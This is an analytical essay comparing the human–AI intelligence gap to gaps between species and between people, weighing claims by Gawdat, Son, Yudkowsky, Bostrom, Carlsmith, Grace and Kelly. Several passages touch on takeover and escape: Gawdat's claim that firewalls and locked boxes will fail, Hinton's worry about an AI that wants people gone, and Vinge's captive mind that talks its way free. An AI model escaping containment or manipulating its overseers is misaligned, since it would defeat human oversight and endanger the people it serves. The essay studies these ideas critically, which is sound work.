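# Einstein and the Fly: Comparing the Gap between Human and Machine Intelligence to Gaps among Animals and People

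## What the comparisons claim and where they come from

An intelligence-gap analogy compares the gap between people and a future AI to a gap between species or between people. The AI is usually a superintelligence, meaning one that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas people care about. Writers have put humanity in the place of the chimpanzee, the gorilla, the dog, the chicken, the goldfish, the cockroach and the fly. Others argue that the gap between a dull person and Albert Einstein is tiny on a scale that covers every possible mind.

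One of the most extreme versions comes from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. In *Scary Smart* (first published in English in 2021), Gawdat (2022) predicts that by 2049 AI will be a billion times cleverer than the cleverest human, and cleverer at everything. He compares the gap between that machine's intelligence and the reader's to the gap between Einstein's and a house fly's. He then asks how people could convince such a being that there is no point in swatting a fly. Firewalls, laws and locked boxes will fail, he thinks, because the cleverest hacker always finds a way past them, and that hacker will soon be a machine. He argues that people should instead act like good parents and set the machines an example worth copying.

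Gawdat repeated the comparison in a 2022 webcast for the property-finance firm Walker & Dunlop, saying, "We are the fly, in that case." He credited the figure of a billion to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had attached it to the year 2045, and gave 2049 as his own date. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects people to multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which would put them on Einstein's side of the comparison.

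He does not always give the same number either. In an interview with the website Thought Economics, he put human intelligence at 1% of the machines', which makes the machines a hundred times as intelligent.

The forecast drew a reply from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The Montreal newspaper La Presse had run the "billion times" claim on 23 January 2022, and Bengio, in *Superintelligence*, a blog post, answered that such predictions have no scientific basis. Research can stall for a long time on one problem, as physics has over the unification of its forces, or it can leap after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. The more exact a prediction of this kind looks, Bengio advised, the warier one should be of it. (He also described Gawdat as an office manager at Google, which undersells the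 job and does nothing for the argument.)

This reply is compatible with much of Gawdat's picture. Bengio was confident that people can build AI smarter than themselves, because brains are complex machines that science increasingly understands, and an AI can have more memory, more data and fewer of the biases that evolution left in human reasoning. But he doubted that the gap would be as large as Gawdat described. Many computational problems run into what he called an exponential wall, where the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even a huge increase in computing power lets a computer solve only a slightly larger one. Nobody yet knows where the limits of intelligence lie, so Bengio saw no grounds for predicting that AI will be "wildly smarter" than people, or for giving any date.

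### How an analogy argues

An argument from analogy takes a known case and a new case that are alike in some respect, and concludes that something true of the known case will also be true of the new one. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) quotes an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave on American public radio in 2015. Bostrom said that people have power over other animals because people are more intelligent, and that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Machines more intelligent than people, he argued, could therefore have power over people. The known case here is people and gorillas, and the new case is AI and people. In both, one party is far more intelligent, and the conclusion is that the other party does not control its own fate.

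The strength of such an argument depends on whether the shared feature produced the result in the known case. If human power over gorillas came from intelligence alone, the inference to AI is good. If it also needed hands, language, large numbers and many generations of accumulated tools, then similarity in intelligence supports the inference less, and one has to ask which of the other ingredients an AI would have or could do without. Brock, an essayist who thinks the comparison has become a substitute for thought, wants interviewers to ask their guests, "Which properties of the animal are we attributing to the software?" He asks for an account of what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who might resist. This is a fair demand, but it shows that the gorilla comparison is incomplete rather than wrong, and a defender can try to supply the missing account.

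Some of these comparisons illustrate a claim without arguing for it. Gawdat forecasts a billionfold gap between human and machine intelligence before he brings in the fly. The fly makes that number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it, so a reader who finds the comparison persuasive still needs separate support for the forecast.

### Four separate claims

The comparisons tend to arrive as a single image, but they make at least four claims:

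- There is much room above the best human performance (this room is called headroom).
- People differ little from one another, compared with the distance to other animals or to a future AI.
- AI will exceed people by some stated multiple.
- The less intelligent party loses control of what happens to it, or can no longer understand it.

Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others. Intelligence far above the human level might be possible even if AI never reaches it. A modest gap might also be enough for people to lose control, and an argument for that doesn't need to say how many times smarter than people an AI would be.

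Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, drew the best-known picture of headroom in 2015. He showed intelligence as a staircase with animals on the lower steps, people some way up, and more steps above them. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton wrote up, he used the same idea, saying that computers may end up above us on the evolutionary ladder as we are above chimpanzees, and that an AI able to improve itself might climb a step an hour. He argues from how little DNA separates people from chimpanzees. A small change in design produced an animal that builds skyscrapers, while chimpanzees cannot follow an explanation of how to build one. This shows that ability can jump where the underlying difference is slight, but it is evidence only about the step below us. Urban's drawing assumes the steps above us, and other arguments have to show that they exist.

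The standard version of the claim that people differ little from one another is a diagram that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. Gawdat goes further, telling Thought Economics that even the difference between people and great apes is "irrelevant" compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence, which implies that differences among people hardly register. The gap between two people takes up a smaller share of the scale as the top of the scale moves up. The claim therefore rests partly on the assumption that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, and it cannot serve as independent evidence for that assumption.

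Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor and major backer of OpenAI, often states the gap as a multiple. When he met South Korea's president in Seoul on 5 December 2025, Son said that the human brain exceeds a goldfish's by a factor of 10,000 and that AI will exceed people by the same factor. "They will be 10,000 times smarter than us," he said, according to RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025).

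Son's other statements make it hard to treat the figure as an estimate. In 2017 he told a Barcelona conference that within three decades a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, according to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. By October 2023 he was predicting an AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, and he compared only people who resisted the technology to goldfish, according to Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). He was using the figure of 10,000 by June 2024, as Daniel (2024) reported in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*. Two years later he told CNBC that AI would be "exponentially smarter than all of us", a remark without a number, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*. The baseline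 changes from the average person to the whole species and back, and Son gives no method for getting from one figure to the next. He may still be right that the gap will be very large, but the multiples express how large he feels it will be.

Loss of control is the claim that most users of the comparisons care about, and there are many examples from 2026. After his pet rabbit bit him in February, the economics writer Noah Smith reflected that a tiger would have killed him. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) argues that people keep pets they can physically restrain, and that until now they have never had to apply this principle to intelligence because nothing on the planet had more of it than they did. He grants that there is "no single unarguable measure of intelligence" and points out that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad,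 solve previously unsolved mathematical problems by itself, and earn top grades in graduate courses. Smith's known case is unusual because it concerns strength. Everyone understands how a tiger's strength endangers its owner, but Brock says the corresponding account for intelligence is missing.

In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview published in July, Elon Musk doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years and compared the coming gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees. He repeated the comparison in *The Builders*, an interview programme that aired in October, according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Musk does not expect this to end badly. Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026) reports that he thinks AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in about five years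 and that the most likely result is an age of abundance. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, is more worried, and his comparison is with chickens. He told CNN that if the gap were like the one between humans and chickens, people could not hope to stop an AI that wanted to be rid of them and would have to make sure that it never wanted to, according to *"אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, from the Israeli site Srugim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar point with gorillas. These animal comparisons are mainly about whether humans would keep control, which is a separate question from whether they would come to harm.

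Losing understanding is also different from losing control. Hugo Rifkind, profiling Gawdat for The Times, included both when he summed up Gawdat's view that people will be no more able to understand or control superintelligent machines than cockroaches are to understand or control people. Most patients cannot follow their surgeon's reasoning but can still refuse the operation, and a prisoner may understand the guards without being able to control them. Urban's comparison of a chimpanzee and a skyscraper is about understanding ("we might not even be able to understand what it did"), while Hinton's comparison with chickens is about control.

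A 2026 use of the comparison runs against its usual purpose. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who believes that superintelligence has already arrived and invites doubters to talk to a current AI model for an hour and then to their ten smartest friends. People had told Sosin to expect something that "thinks thoughts as far past us as mine are past my dog". Instead, he writes, he got a tool that beats people at a startling range of tasks and is somehow incremental. If he is right about present systems, an AI can surpass the best humans at a great deal without a gap like one between species. His observation does not rule out such a gap later, but it does count against the assumption that being smarter than us means being to us as we are to dogs.

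### From Pope's Newton to charts of computing power

The comparison predates computers. Alexander Pope's *An Essay on Man* (1733–34) imagines superior beings who watch a mortal work out the laws of nature, admire such wisdom in an earthly shape, and show a Newton "as we shew an Ape", like a curiosity at a fair. The lines already contain the ideas of headroom above humans and a narrow human range, since the greatest scientist of the age ranks as a clever animal. Pope could take the higher ranks for granted because he wrote within the tradition of a great chain of being, which ran from the lowest creatures through humanity to the angels. A modern writer who uses the same image for AI can't rely on that tradition and needs another reason to think there are ranks above ours.

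Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good compares the machine with the best human at each activity, which only requires ranking them. He doesn't use animals or say how many times more intelligent the machine would be. How far machines could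 improve depends on whether each generation finds the next improvement easier or harder, and we can't determine that from the definition alone.

Comparisons with animals returned through estimates of computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in Scientific American how completely robotics had failed to live up to the predictions of the 1950s. He attributed the failure to computers that were far too weak. In a 1998 paper he estimated that matching the work of the human retina would take about 1 billion instructions per second. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times the size of the retina, he put the figure for the whole brain at 100 trillion. He used the same scaling for smaller nervous systems, which placed insects, mice and humans on one scale of computing power, with the machines of each decade moving up past them. Kurzweil's charts, in his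 books of 1999 and 2005, plot the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy and mark the levels of one insect brain, one mouse brain, one human brain and all human brains together.

These charts gave the single-scale view an axis with units, which it had always lacked. On that view, animals, people and machines can be ranked, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. The charts also made it seem natural to describe differences in intelligence as multiples, since it makes sense to say that one computer performs a billion times as many calculations as another. But the units measure computing power. Reading the charts as charts of intelligence requires the further assumption that ability follows from computing power, at a known rate, across very different kinds of brain and machine. Moravec's estimates were a serious attempt to predict when hardware would stop being the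 obstacle, but they do not measure how much smarter a mouse is than a fly.

### What "intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean

Part of the difficulty is that the people who use these words do not agree on what they mean. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from experts, and no two quite matched. Legg and Hutter summarized intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The psychologist Edwin Boring, explaining the new IQ tests to the public in 1923, defined it narrowly as what the tests test. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*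 proposes instead that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so measuring an AI against one person leaves out most of what people can do.

The choice of definition affects the comparison between Einstein and a fly. On Boring's definition the comparison fails, because no test exists that both could take. On Legg and Hutter's, both can be ranked, with Einstein surely higher. Chollet's definition excludes the skills each was born with and measures how fast they learn new ones, which would probably preserve the order but could change the distance a great deal. On the collective view, Einstein is the wrong figure to choose, since his work depended on journals, colleagues and mathematics developed by others. Musk's "sum of human intelligence" is closer to the standard this view implies, although he does not say how to add minds together. Gawdat told Thought Economics that "we don't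 really know what intelligence is", and used the ability to comprehend complex concepts, solve problems and plan as a working definition.

"Superintelligence" has the same problem. The usual definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, is relative to people and requires a mind to greatly exceed them in virtually all domains of interest. Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team has built a test for superintelligence, uses an absolute standard. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. Zenil's standard is an upper limit, so nothing could be a billion times better at the same tasks than a mind that meets it. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether there is such a limit.

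Bostrom also distinguished three ways of being superintelligent:

- Speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a copy of a human brain running 10,000 times as fast as the original, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far outstrips that of any existing group.
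- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, in the way that human thought differs from that of other animals.

Comparisons to a goldfish or a fly illustrate a difference in the quality of intelligence. Speeding up a fly's brain would only produce a very fast fly. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the same point in 1993 when he wondered whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A figure such as 10,000 times fits speed much better, and Bostrom's fast thesis-writer would reach it without having any thought that a person could not follow. Son's remark in Seoul therefore combines a number that suits one form of superintelligence with an animal that suits another. Einstein is also used inconsistently. Scientific American's article uses him to illustrate a large difference in quality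 between his mind and a less able person's, while Yudkowsky's diagram places the same two people almost together.

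## The case that humans fill a small part of a long scale

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes two drawings of intelligence. The first shows how it looks in everyday life, as a horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He writes that people deal socially only with other people, so they take the human extremes for the extremes of intelligence itself. The second drawing is meant for thinking about AI. It puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of the line, which continues to the right with nobody else marked on it.

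He places people close together on the scale because their brains share the same anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design. He calls the relevant measure "brain-design-distance" and holds that it is far smaller between two people than between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

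The essay also describes a third scale, which the researcher Carl Shulman thought some academics had in mind when they discussed transhumanism, the project of using technology to raise human abilities. This scale runs at even intervals from a mouse through a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor and a transhuman to Einstein, so it ranks a technologically enhanced human below Einstein.

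At the Singularity Summit of 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to Yudkowsky's second drawing. "I think Einstein should be way off on the right," he said. Yudkowsky was speechless, but he has since answered in writing that the right-hand side belongs to far greater minds, such as a Jupiter Brain (a computer the size of a planet) and the vast intelligences of science fiction. He admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that evolution shaped human brains for tasks like chasing deer and arguing over who deserves more of the meat. Even with trillions of synapses, they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Einstein's achievement was to repurpose such a brain for physics, and a mind designed for physics could presumably do much better.

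This answers half of the objection. Hofstadter may have meant that there is little room above Einstein on the scale, and the brain's poor arithmetic is a fair reply to that. But he may have meant that Einstein is far from the village idiot, perhaps further than the idiot is from the chimpanzee. Planet-sized computers don't answer that, because extending the scale doesn't change the size of one gap relative to the other.

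In 2008 a reader challenged Yudkowsky on this point by separating two scales, one ranking minds by the design work needed to build them and the other by what they can accomplish. People are surely close together in design work, since evolution took far longer to get from apes to people than to produce the differences among people. The spacing is less clear in accomplishment, because Einstein solved problems that the village idiot could not begin. Yudkowsky granted that the scales differ and that his spacing is less obvious for accomplishment, but he warned against judging ability by achievements. An Einstein locked in an asylum would look much less intelligent in the history books than an identical twin who was free to do physics. If a virus killed enough of the cleverest people, the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a fast-food restaurant in our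 world. These examples show that achievements can exaggerate differences in ability, but not how large those differences are.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put AI on the line in the drawing and forecast that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, summarizes Bostrom's view that people are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community, rather than the pinnacle of evolution. In a TED talk quoted in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), Bostrom said AI would reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after still more. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he said,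 referring to the theoretical physicist.

Neither man gives the line any units. Bostrom briefly answers people who deny that intelligence has a single scale by noting that he drew one line for simplicity and could have used a profile with many dimensions. When writers do add numbers, humans can end up spread out rather than bunched together. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains the pace of AI progress with an extended IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average people 100 and Einstein 200. The FAQ warns in capital letters that IQ does not work this way. Still, its numbers put the idiot 140 points below Einstein and only 30 above the chimpanzee, so a text written to explain Bostrom's worry uses a scale that fits Hofstadter's view.

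### Six premises and three conclusions

Written out in full, the reasoning has these premises:

1. The human brain works under tight limits on size, speed, energy and memory, and those limits come from biology.
2. A machine can escape many of these limits, and a machine that does so can think much better than any person.
3. All human brains have the same parts in nearly the same arrangement.
4. Human brains differ much more from chimpanzee brains than they do from one another.
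5. Where two minds differ little in design, AI developers need little work to get from the ability of one to the ability of the other.
6. AI progress does not slow down around the human level.

The conclusion that headroom is large depends only on premises 1 and 2, so it could be true even if the village idiot and Einstein were very far apart in intelligence.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that human brains are nearly identical in design, at least compared with the differences between species. Anatomists and geneticists can check this without knowing anything about AI, and it would be true even if no machine ever outthought a person.

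The conclusion that AI will cross the human range quickly depends on premises 3 to 6, and also on premises 1 and 2 if the AI is to keep going beyond Einstein. It is the boldest of the three conclusions and has the most ways to fail. Bostrom's train illustrates this conclusion. Someone who finds the other two convincing after looking at the drawing may accept this forecast too, although the drawing doesn't show premises 5 and 6.

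### Grounds for headroom

The best argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level rests on the brain's physical limits rather than on comparisons with animals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the main figures. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1 quadrillion synapses. Its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, and its signals travel at no more than hundreds of metres a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A computer chip can run at 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times the top firing rate of a neuron, and signals in optical cable travel about a million times faster than signals in nerves. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and it does not tire within hours or decline over decades as a brain does. Carlsmith concludes that human abilities are nowhere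 near any hard limit.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, add advantages that come from being software. They list six, all of which grow as computing power grows:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. |
| Speed of internal processing | More computing power lets a system take its steps faster or take more of them in parallel. |
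| Working memory and memorization | Today's systems already memorize large parts of the internet, and the technical ceiling is probably much higher. |
| Independence from particular hardware | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running. |
| Exact copying | Operators can duplicate a system together with everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or restart the copies. |
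| Sharing of experience | Copies can pool records of what they have done and, if they are alike enough, the raw signals from which they learn. |

A person has no equivalent of the last two. Einstein could teach students, but he could not transfer his memory to them, and nobody could make a copy of him. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that people also benefit from faster computers, but they expect AI systems to benefit much more, which would widen the gap as hardware improves.

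The same report names some disadvantages of machines. Brains use analog computation, which could in principle take less energy. Genewein and colleagues also cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people think well partly because they communicate so slowly. Having to compress what they say forces them to build deep models and abstractions. A machine that can communicate much faster might never need such abstractions and so might never form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of these abstractions second-hand, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

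All of this firmly establishes premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is about thinking, while these figures, like Moravec's, describe hardware.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed to separate weak from strong superhumanity, roughly what Bostrom later called speed and quality superintelligence. If the dog never reaches a human insight, then speed alone cannot supply what it lacks. Vinge adds that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might be another matter. The thought experiment therefore allows for intelligence above the human level but attributes part of it to wiring, which figures for clock speed and cable length do little to measure.

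Multiples such as Son's make more sense for the speed of intelligence than for its quality. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what multiplying the quality of the searcher's intelligence by ten would mean.

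The dog example is a weaker argument against sped-up human minds than against sped-up dogs, though. People can write things down, build instruments and correct their own methods, so a thousand years of human thought adds up to a good deal. Vinge imagines a prisoner shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He supposes the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release, given some years of the prisoner's own time. He expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but that would give it tens of thousands of years to think. Speed alone could be worth a lot, even if Vinge is right that a better kind of mind would be worth more.

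The serious objection to premise 2 is that better hardware may bring shrinking returns. In a passage that Brundage quotes, Yoshua Bengio, whose concern about an exponential wall also led him to reject Gawdat's forecast, noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent, and suggested that a wall of complexity could explain why. If there is such a wall, Bengio said, we might one day have computers as smart as people with quick access to much more knowledge, which is far from what Bostrom had in mind. Whales are evidence against the idea that size is enough, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that a better design at a larger size would help, since a whale's brain is not a human brain scaled up.

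Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a mathematical version of the pessimistic case, though he rejects it. It assumes that each equal step in performance requires multiplying the effort, as in many search problems. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself then gains only log(*w*). If it reinvests the gain, it reaches log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is a million and the logarithms are natural, the first round yields about 13.8 and reinvesting that yields about 0.00001 more, so improvement nearly stops after the first round. Under the same assumption, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.

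Yudkowsky counters this with the history of our own ancestors. If returns to brain design had been falling so steeply, each new stage should have taken evolution many times longer than the one before. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is still evidence that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution reached humans, and it would be a strange coincidence if they collapsed exactly there. The argument can't rule out a collapse somewhat further on.

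Machines have since provided more direct evidence. In 2021, Carlsmith could point to calculation, games and image recognition. Genewein and colleagues can point to AI systems that constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, a problem mathematicians had long wanted to resolve. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count, but they add that even a system far above us would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. There is therefore good evidence of room above the best human performance, and machines have already surpassed that performance on some tasks. How much room there is across all tasks remains unknown, and the length of Yudkowsky's line is a guess.

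### What the chimpanzee proves

Defenders of the argument still cite animals, with good reason. The step from chimpanzees to people, which Urban illustrated with skyscrapers, shows that a modest change in a brain can come with an immense change in what a species can do. Anyone who claims that a modest improvement in a mind can never matter much has to explain why the human case isn't a counterexample.

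But we cannot infer from one case how large the next change will be. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this point in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the same reading group's *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom stresses that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave mankind its spectacular power. Davis replies that a much larger increase, over the whole earlier history of animals, had no such effect. Carlsmith, who is more sympathetic to Bostrom's worry, similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

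Achievement in the animal record is not proportional to brains, since one large increase in brains brought little achievement and a small one brought a great deal. One natural explanation is that our ancestors crossed a threshold. Perhaps they became just able to pass on and build up knowledge over generations, and everything else followed from that. If this is right, there may be further thresholds above us, and the next step could be as dramatic as the last. Or there may be none, and a smarter mind would do what we do with fewer mistakes and less delay. The human case is compatible with both Bostrom's expectation that a supercomputer will compare to people as people compare to mice, and the alternative Davis raises, that it might compare to us as Einstein compares to everyone else.

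Carlsmith also notes that a lone person without education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Some of the gap between the two species therefore comes from accumulated culture, which chimpanzees have little of. An AI trained on human writing starts with that culture, so it cannot gain it again.

### From similar brains to similar abilities

The animal comparison is also hard to reconcile with the other half of the drawing, which puts the village idiot close to Einstein. The comparison works by showing that a small difference in design can produce an enormous difference in ability, but the village idiot and Einstein belong close together only if a small difference in design means a small difference in ability. A defender can hold both views if there is an independent way to measure how far apart two designs are, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom do not seem to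 use the same measure. Yudkowsky treats the difference in design between a chimpanzee and the village idiot as very large, while Bostrom's argument about human power treats the change in the brain as comparatively small.

Shared brain parts do not settle how far apart two minds are on the line either. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that test it too would belong next to Einstein. The three brains must differ in size, proportion, wiring and fine detail, but nobody has a rule that converts those differences into distances. A small difference in structure can have a large effect. For example, one wrong character can stop a computer program from running, though a person comparing the two versions side by side might take a while to find it.

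Carlsmith, by contrast, counts the differences in cognitive ability among people and across species as a reason to expect that much better minds are possible. This is sensible, because if brains built to one plan vary a lot in what they can do, brains built to a better plan might do still more. But human variation is stronger evidence the wider the human range is, and Yudkowsky's drawing shows that range as narrow.

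Even if all human brains share one design (premise 3), premise 5 does not follow. Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, explains why in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some do a few hundred miles an hour and others can barely crawl. A hobbyist who is building a car from scratch, and has nearly got it to two miles an hour, sees how alike the rocket cars are and concludes that the new car will soon be as fast as the fast ones. That is a mistake, because a slow rocket car may be a fast one with a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair, while designing a rocket car took about two centuries, starting from the first thing that could roll.

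Grace suggests that the smartest people may be better specimens of the same design as everyone else, rather than having a better design. Much of the variation in human intelligence could come from harmful mutations, which arise in every generation while natural selection removes them. The balance between those two processes would then determine how widely people vary, regardless of how hard it is to engineer greater intelligence. She gives the extreme example of a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago but did not then quickly pass the level of a living one.

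Grace acknowledges that human variation would be some evidence about engineering if the harm one mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing one small improvement. Knowing more about where the variation comes from would also help. She concludes only that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about how quickly AI will pass them, and that seems right. An AI might perform like the village idiot because it has a first-rate design with one fault, and then a single repair could carry it past Einstein. The drawing would put it at the same point if its developers were still missing most of what makes a mind work.

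### Whether the train would stop

Without premise 5, a forecast of a quick crossing needs other support, and Bostrom offers some. As Brundage reports, he treats the growth of a system's intelligence as effort ("optimization power") divided by difficulty ("recalcitrance"). Growth is fast if effort rises or difficulty falls around the human level, and he gives reasons to expect both. Effort may rise because a system that can do research can add its own work to that of its developers. Difficulty may fall because the system may find easy gains, such as spare hardware to run on or a library it has only just become able to read.

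*Superintelligence 6*, another discussion from the reading group, raises a good objection to the easy gains. Developers would probably have used them before their system reached human level. An AI that reads very fast, for example, would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. This is roughly what happened, since language models took in a large part of the internet long before they could match experts. A participant also points out that Yudkowsky's remark about anthropomorphism, which Bostrom quotes in support of a fast crossing, concerns perception. People who see everything below the village idiot as dumb may overlook years of steady progress and then be startled, even if AI had been improving at the same pace throughout.

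The effort side of the division is more promising for Bostrom, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper concentrates on it. Yudkowsky borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to by splitting atoms. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, which was enough to double the neutron count every two minutes. For AI, he uses *k* to mean how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below one, progress fizzles out; if it is slightly above one, progress speeds up gradually, as economies do; if it is far above one, progress explodes. Yudkowsky explains in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy, and he does take only the arithmetic from the reactor. He expects a high value because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, while an AI could. He also quotes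 the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the key assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Testing the thesis or estimating *k* requires measurements of how AI research responds to more and better researchers, which comparisons with mice or village idiots don't provide.

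Such an explosion also needs a starting point, and it is not clear that this should be the human level. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, accepts the long scale. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he describes human intelligence as one point on a wide spectrum that begins with the cockroach and passes through the mouse. But he argues that if our level is nothing special, there is no reason to treat it as a tipping point after which progress must accelerate. Even a machine smarter than its designers might not be smart enough to set off runaway improvement. Walsh's argument counts equally against a natural barrier at the human level, so it gives no reason to expect AI to speed up or slow down as it passes through the human range. The time AI takes to cross that range has been recorded for individual tasks.

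Walsh also asks which human a machine would have to pass, and the answer changes how far the machine has to go. Genewein and colleagues set human-level AI at roughly the median person. They call a system superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time. By that standard, an AI would have to go from the ability of one ordinary person to that of an entire research field, and it would pass Einstein fairly early.

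## The case that intelligence is not a single quantity

Yudkowsky's line, Urban's staircase, and any claim that AI will be some number of times smarter than people all depend on the view that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. If minds can't be placed on one scale, there are no distances along it to compare.

### Kelly's squirrel and Felten's centre fielder

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found the magazine Wired, made the best-known attack on the view that intelligence is a single quantity in 2017. He objected to the graph in Bostrom's book, which shows intelligence rising from a small animal to a genius as if it were loudness in decibels. Kelly thinks this ranking is left over from the ladder of being, the tradition that Pope drew on for his Newton. Evolution has no such ladder. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all come from unbroken lines of ancestors that reproduced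 successfully for three billion years, so Kelly counts them as equally evolved.

Two species can be equally evolved but differ in intelligence, just as they can differ in weight. Kelly's better argument is that there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as a squirrel, a parrot, a blue whale and an octopus by intelligence. Zoologists measure many types of cognition, but they have no single measure that covers them all. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any person's ability, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours.

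Kelly concludes that a mind is a bundle of abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects AI to bring many new kinds of thinking, each better than ours in some ways, but no single machine that does everything better. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but after 200 years no single machine beats an average human at everything that human does.

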